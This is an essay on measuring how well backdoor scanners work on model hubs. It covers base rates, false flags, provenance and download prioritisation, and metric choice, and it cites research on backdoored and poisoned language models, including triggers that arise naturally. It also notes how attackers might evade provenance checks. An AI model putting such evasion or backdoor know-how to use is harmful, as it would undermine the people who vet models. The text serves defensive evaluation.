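A working trigger is much stronger evidence than a high score because it proves that the model has the triggered behaviour. Reviewers can try the trigger on new prompts and send it to the publisher, who can check it independently. But a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because triggers can also arise naturally.

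A scanner may recover a string that the attacker didn't choose. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' Llama 3.1 models, a garbled question that shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger set off the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses in backdoored language models. Reviewers may therefore be unable to tell from a string's wording whether someone chose it.

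Comparing a model with the one it came from can help show when a behaviour appeared. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the base version of Alibaba's official Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate the Instruct version on ordinary prompts, then compared the two. They differed most on politically sensitive topics about China, and a similar comparison of Llama 2 models showed no such effect. This suggests that something in Qwen's later training caused the difference, but the researchers accept that they can't tell from this whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

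Even proof that someone deliberately poisoned a model wouldn't necessarily show that the uploader did it, because the uploader might have trained the model on data that somebody else had poisoned. A hub could reasonably quarantine a model because a harmful trigger works, but it would need other evidence, such as the training data or the account's history, before accusing the uploader.

### Using provenance to choose models

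Information about where a model came from can raise the prevalence in the group a hub scans. If a group contains a share *b* of the backdoored models and a share *s* of all models, then

prevalence in the group = π × *b* / *s*

Suppose recently created accounts with names resembling those of well-known publishers uploaded 5 per cent of the illustrative hub's models and half of its backdoored ones. Of these uploads, 1 in 1,000 would be backdoored, ten times the rate for the whole hub. HTell would flag about 50 backdoored and 1,054 clean models among them, a precision of 4.5 per cent. Scanning only these uploads would leave the operators about 20,000 fewer false flags to review, but it would miss the other 50 backdoored models.

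The provenance check in this example works like another test, with a TPR of 50 per cent, an FPR of about 5 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 10. It uses different information from a scanner, so its errors are more likely to be independent of the scanner's. Both might still flag the same clean models if, for example, new accounts tend to belong to hobbyists who train clean models in unusual ways.

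Some warning signs, such as the lack of an identifiable dataset, are too common to help much. Jewitt and colleagues could link only 26 per cent of the models they studied to an identifiable dataset. If the same were true of the illustrative hub, and every backdoored model were among the other 74 per cent, scanning only those would raise the prevalence among the scanned models by a factor of 1.35. Attackers can also avoid suspicion by naming a plausible dataset or waiting until an account looks established.

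Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations combine provenance checks with other safeguards, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs while it runs. They don't estimate how much more common backdoors are among models of doubtful origin, so the factor of ten above is only an illustration.

### Scanning the most downloaded models

Choosing models by downloads doesn't require guessing which uploaders are dishonest. The table takes the download shares that Hugging Face and theCUBE Research reported and applies them to the illustrative hub, using HTell's FPR.

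| Models scanned | Share of downloads covered | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most popular | 49.6% | 2 |
| 15,000 most popular | 99.2% | About 316 |
| All 1,000,000 | 100% | 21,098 |

If popular models are backdoored as often as others, precision is still 0.47 per cent when only popular models are scanned. But scanning the top 15,000 covers almost every download and produces 1.5 per cent of the false flags that scanning the whole hub would, so each review protects about 66 times as many downloads. Two false flags among the top 100 would be few enough to investigate each thoroughly.

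Microsoft already offers malware scanning for "high-visibility models" on its Foundry platform. A hub could similarly scan each model for backdoors when its downloads pass a certain level, and again whenever its weights change.

Prioritising scans by download count gives little protection against an attack on a single organisation. An attacker who persuades one bank to use an obscure model needs only one download, and the harm could be greater than the harm from a backdoor in a popular model that hobbyists use.

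### A firm with 20 models

That bank could scan the model itself. Suppose a firm wants to vet 20 image classifiers, all of them in fact clean, with HTell. The chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.0211)²⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

The 95 per cent confidence interval for HTell's FPR is 1.0 to 4.0 per cent, which would put the chance of at least one false flag among the 20 models between about 18 and 56 per cent. This assumes independent errors. If several of the 20 came from the same base model, the chance of any false flag would be lower, but false flags would be more likely to occur together.

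The firm faces the same base-rate problem as the hub. If 1 in 10,000 of the models it considers has a backdoor, a flagged model has only a 0.47 per cent chance of having one. But the firm would usually have no more than one or two flags to investigate, each taking perhaps four hours. It could run a slower test, ask the publisher about the training data, or choose another model. Unlike a hub, it can reject a clean model without harming the publisher's reputation or taking the model away from anyone else.

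## Metrics that fit a hub

The most useful results a scanner's developers can publish are its TPR and FPR at a threshold they fixed before the test. A hub's operators can combine those rates with their own assumptions about prevalence, reviewing time and costs, which they can't do with an AUC. Other measures help with particular decisions, and most distinguish between detectors A and B, the two hypothetical detectors that each have an AUC of 0.95. A catches 90 per cent of backdoored models with almost no false flags, while B flags 5 per cent of clean models before it catches any backdoored ones.

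| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best accuracy on an evenly split benchmark | 95% | 97.5% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.01% | 90% | 0% |
| Average TPR over FPRs up to 1% (partial AUC) | 90% | 0% |
| Highest precision on the illustrative hub | Nearly 100% | 0.2% |
| Backdoored models found in 1,000 reviews | 90 | 0 |
| Net benefit, if one caught backdoor is worth 1,000 false flags | 90 | 50 |

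Of these measures, B does better only on even-split accuracy, because that measure weights false positives and false negatives equally. Anyone who chose a scanner by benchmark accuracy would pick B, even though it would be useless to most hubs.

### TPR at a fixed low FPR

To get this figure, developers set the threshold so that only a small share of clean models, such as 0.01 per cent, score above it, then report the share of backdoored models that score above it. Operators can then work out how many backdoors they would find if they could tolerate about 100 false flags. On the illustrative hub, the two-normal scanner with an AUC of 0.99 would flag about 33 backdoored and 100 clean models. One flag in four would be correct, compared with one in 214 for HTell.

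Carlini and colleagues argue for this measure in membership inference. They imagine two attacks with the same accuracy on a balanced set. The first identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05 per cent of the time about anybody. The second is practically useless, but the first seriously breaches some people's privacy, although its AUC is only about 51 per cent.

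They recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1 or 0.001 per cent, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On those axes, FPRs between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent take up as much room as those between 10 and 100 per cent, so readers can see the part of the curve that an ordinary plot squeezes against the edge. Readers can also check the TPR at FPRs other than the one the developers chose.

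The argument only partly applies to hubs. An attacker who identifies one person in 1,000 has succeeded, but a scanner that caught one backdoor in 1,000 would probably find nothing on the illustrative hub. A hub needs a low FPR and a reasonably high TPR at the same threshold.

### Small test sets and partial AUC

Estimates of low FPRs are very noisy when the test set is small. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek et al., 2020) gives the example of 10,000 negative cases and an FPR of 0.1 per cent, or ten false positives. A few more or fewer by chance would change the measured rate considerably.

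*Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) warns that tests with fewer than 100,000 samples underestimate false positive rates between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent. Backdoor benchmarks usually have far fewer samples.

One possible remedy is partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve. Dividing it by the width of that part gives the average TPR there. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, reports partial AUC alongside the TPR at low FPRs and argues that partial AUC is more stable because it summarises a range. But it still depends on the few clean models that score highest. HTell's main test had 426 clean models, so a range of FPRs up to 1 per cent would cover only the top four.

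The average also depends mostly on the upper end of the range. Nine tenths of the range from zero to 0.1 per cent lies above 0.01 per cent, where the illustrative hub would have more than 100 false flags.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* makes the more basic objection that nobody can say what FPR is tolerable without knowing the prevalence and the TPR. An FPR of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 false flags on the illustrative hub. Operators might accept those if the scanner also found 90 backdoored models, but not if it found two. Partial AUC therefore seems better suited to comparing research detectors than to deciding whether to run one.

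### Precision and recall at a stated prevalence

Precision matters most when operators are deciding what to do about a flagged model, such as whether to label it publicly. Brabec and colleagues suggest using Bayes' theorem to calculate precision for a range of prevalences and plotting the results on a logarithmic scale. Their example is a hypothetical classifier with a TPR (also called recall) of 60 per cent and an FPR of 0.1 per cent. Its precision would be as follows:

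| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% |

Errors in the TPR and FPR lead to errors in precision. In one of Brabec and colleagues' examples, the TPR could be anywhere from 54 to 66 per cent and the FPR from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent. With those ranges, precision on the illustrative hub could be from 3.5 to 11.7 per cent.

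Researchers sometimes discard test cases until the set has the prevalence they want. Brabec and colleagues tried this with a classifier that recognises photographs of agama lizards. They made 30 test sets, each time discarding some of the other photographs at random, and the precision-recall curves varied considerably even though each set still had 5,000 images. They recommend keeping every case and using the formula. This makes even more sense for backdoors, because a realistic set of 10,000 models would contain only one backdoored model, so the measured TPR would be either zero or 100 per cent.

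People often combine precision and recall into one number, such as F1, their harmonic mean. On a benchmark where half the models are backdoored, B has an F1 of 0.98 and A has 0.95. On the illustrative hub, A still has 0.95, but B has 0.004. B has the higher F1 only if more than about 31 per cent of models are backdoored. Brabec and colleagues show that ranking two classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve can also give opposite results as prevalence changes, and they warn that researchers could choose a prevalence at which their own method wins. An F1 score or an area under the precision-recall curve therefore means little unless the prevalence is reported with it.

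Operators could also decide what share of flags can be false and look for the highest recall within that limit. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) uses this kind of criterion. If operators required at least half of all flags to be correct, A would catch 90 of the illustrative hub's 100 backdoored models, B would catch none, and the two-normal scanner with an AUC of 0.99 would catch about 21.

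### AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve

Many researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when positive cases are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that AUC can be deceptive when classes are severely imbalanced, because many false positives may still be a small share of all negatives.

McDermott and colleagues reject the claim that class imbalance is a reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

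The area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the area under the precision-recall curve respond differently to improvements in a scanner. The ranking B C B C C B C C, from most to least suspicious, with backdoored models marked B and clean ones C, has an AUC of 11/15. Its average precision, which approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, is the mean of the precision at each backdoored model: (1 + 2/3 + 1/2) / 3, or 0.72. If a better scanner moves one backdoored model past the clean model just above it, AUC rises by 1/15 whichever model moves, but average precision rises to 0.83 if the second backdoored model moves and to 0.76 if the third does.

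| Change | New AUC | New average precision |
|---|---|---|
| The second backdoored model moves from third to second | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| The third backdoored model moves from sixth to fifth | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The two changes raise the AUC by the same amount, but the one near the top raises average precision more than three times as much. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the precision-recall area when false positives do much more harm than misses, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. A hub that can review only its highest-scoring models is in a similar position. Because its reviewing time is limited, the top of the ranking would matter even if backdoors were common.

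Tuning a classifier to increase its precision-recall area can also favour groups with higher prevalence. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5 per cent positives and the other with 1 per cent. Tuning for this area mainly helped the first group, and in a more realistic version of the experiment it worsened the ranking within the second. If most of a developer's backdoored examples were image classifiers, tuning a scanner this way could improve it on image classifiers but make it worse on language models.

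Both areas also average over many thresholds that a hub would never use. McDermott and colleagues write that the areas mainly serve to compare methods, while the curves can help people who deploy one. A hub's operators would be better off with the full curves, or with the rates at the threshold they intend to use.

### Backdoored models found within a review budget

If reviewers have time for 1,000 models, the operators can estimate how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring models would be backdoored. This measure is the easiest to use when deciding how many reviewers to hire. The table gives the results for the two-normal scanner with an AUC of 0.99, assuming four hours per review.

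| Models reviewed | Backdoored models found | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 40,000 |

The first 100 reviews would find 30 backdoored models, while the last 9,000 would find only 26 more. Operators could use a table like this to decide when to stop reviewing.

The result depends on the hub's size. If the hub tripled in size and the prevalence stayed the same, 1,000 reviews would find about 132 of its 300 backdoored models, or 44 per cent instead of 57. Developers should therefore publish the ROC curve as well, so that operators of other hubs can calculate their own figures.

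### Net benefit and expected cost

Net benefit also takes account of the harm that each error causes. Doctors use it to judge whether a predictive model improves decisions. For a hub, it is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × C_FP / C_FN) / number of models scanned

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the loss averted by acting on a backdoored model. The comparison of A and B above leaves out the division, so the result is in backdoored models. If a caught backdoor is worth 1,000 false alarms, B's 100 catches minus its roughly 50,000 false flags come to 100 − 50, or 50.

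*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends comparing the result with two simple policies. For a hub, these would be flagging every model and flagging none. If a caught backdoor is worth 100 false alarms, B's net benefit is −400, and the hub would do better to flag nothing. B beats A only if a caught backdoor is worth more than about 5,000 false alarms.

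Expected cost, which is closely related to net benefit, adds up the costs of missed backdoors and false alarms at any assumed prevalence. It is less sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities because the user looks for the threshold with the lowest total cost, whereas the cost ratio determines the threshold for net benefit.

The guide illustrates this with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The assumed costs implied a threshold of 10 per cent, but the expected cost was lowest at 6 per cent. There were 23 per cent more malignant tumours than the model had predicted, which probably explains why the lower threshold worked better.

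Both measures depend on how harmful a missed backdoor is relative to a false alarm, which a hub can only guess. Its operators could plot the result over a range of values for this ratio and see whether their decision changes.

### Recall weighted by downloads

Ordinary recall counts every backdoored model equally, although some reach far more people than others. A hub could weight each one by its downloads:

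weighted recall = downloads of caught backdoored models / downloads of all backdoored models

A measure that accounts for downloads would help operators judge how much a scan protects users. It can't distinguish A from B because their descriptions don't include downloads.

The main weakness of download-weighted recall is that one popular model can determine the result. Suppose a hub has 100 backdoored models, one with a million downloads and the other 99 with 100 each. A scanner that missed ten of the 100 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of a weighted recall of 99.9 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of one below 1 per cent. Operators should therefore look at ordinary recall too.

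### Correcting a probability for the hub's prevalence

Some scanners return a probability instead of an arbitrary score. If the probabilities are calibrated on an even split, so that 99 of every 100 models rated at 99 per cent are backdoored, they will be far too high on a hub. Users can correct them by converting each probability to odds and multiplying:

hub odds = benchmark odds × (prevalence odds on the hub / prevalence odds on the benchmark)

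On an even split, the prevalence odds are 1, and a probability of 99 per cent is odds of 99 to 1. On the illustrative hub, the prevalence odds are 1/9,999, so those odds become 99 × 1/9,999, or about 0.0099, which is a probability of about 1 per cent.

| Probability on an even split | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.0% | 0.98% | 0.10% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
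| 99.99% | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

The correction assumes that the scanner scores each kind of model the same way on the hub as on the benchmark. It also requires probabilities very close to 100 per cent to be accurate, which developers can check only with a very large test.

Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's teams clipped their probabilities to limit cross-entropy penalties. This clipping would remove such extreme probabilities. If a detector never returns more than 99 per cent, no model on the illustrative hub can have a corrected probability above about 1 per cent. All the models at that limit are also tied, so reviewers can't tell which to examine first.

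TrojAI's switch to ROC-AUC removed the reason for clipping probabilities. It also removed the reward for calibration, but developers can recalibrate the probabilities afterwards. Recalibration keeps the models in the same order, so it can't improve a poor ranking.

Cross-entropy would be a poor measure for a hub. A program that gave every model on the illustrative hub a 0.01 per cent probability of being backdoored would have a cross-entropy of about 0.001, far lower than the 0.09 that TrojAI's weight-statistics detector achieved in its best rounds. Yet it would be useless for finding backdoors, because it would give backdoored and clean models the same score.

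### What a scanner's report should state

The results that NIST lists for its TrojAI leaderboard include cross-entropy, Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities), ROC-AUC and running time, but not TPR or FPR. Research papers leave gaps too. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences rarely report execution time, and that only about 58 per cent of the defences had considered an attacker who adapts to them. A report that a hub could use would state:

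- the threshold, which the developers should fix before the test, because choosing it afterwards tends to make the results look better
- the TPR for each type of attack, including attacks by people who know how the scanner works
- the FPR with its 95 per cent confidence interval, and the number and source of the clean models
- the prevalence the developers assumed, and the precision that follows from it
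- the expected number of flags per million models
- the time per model, and the hardware used.
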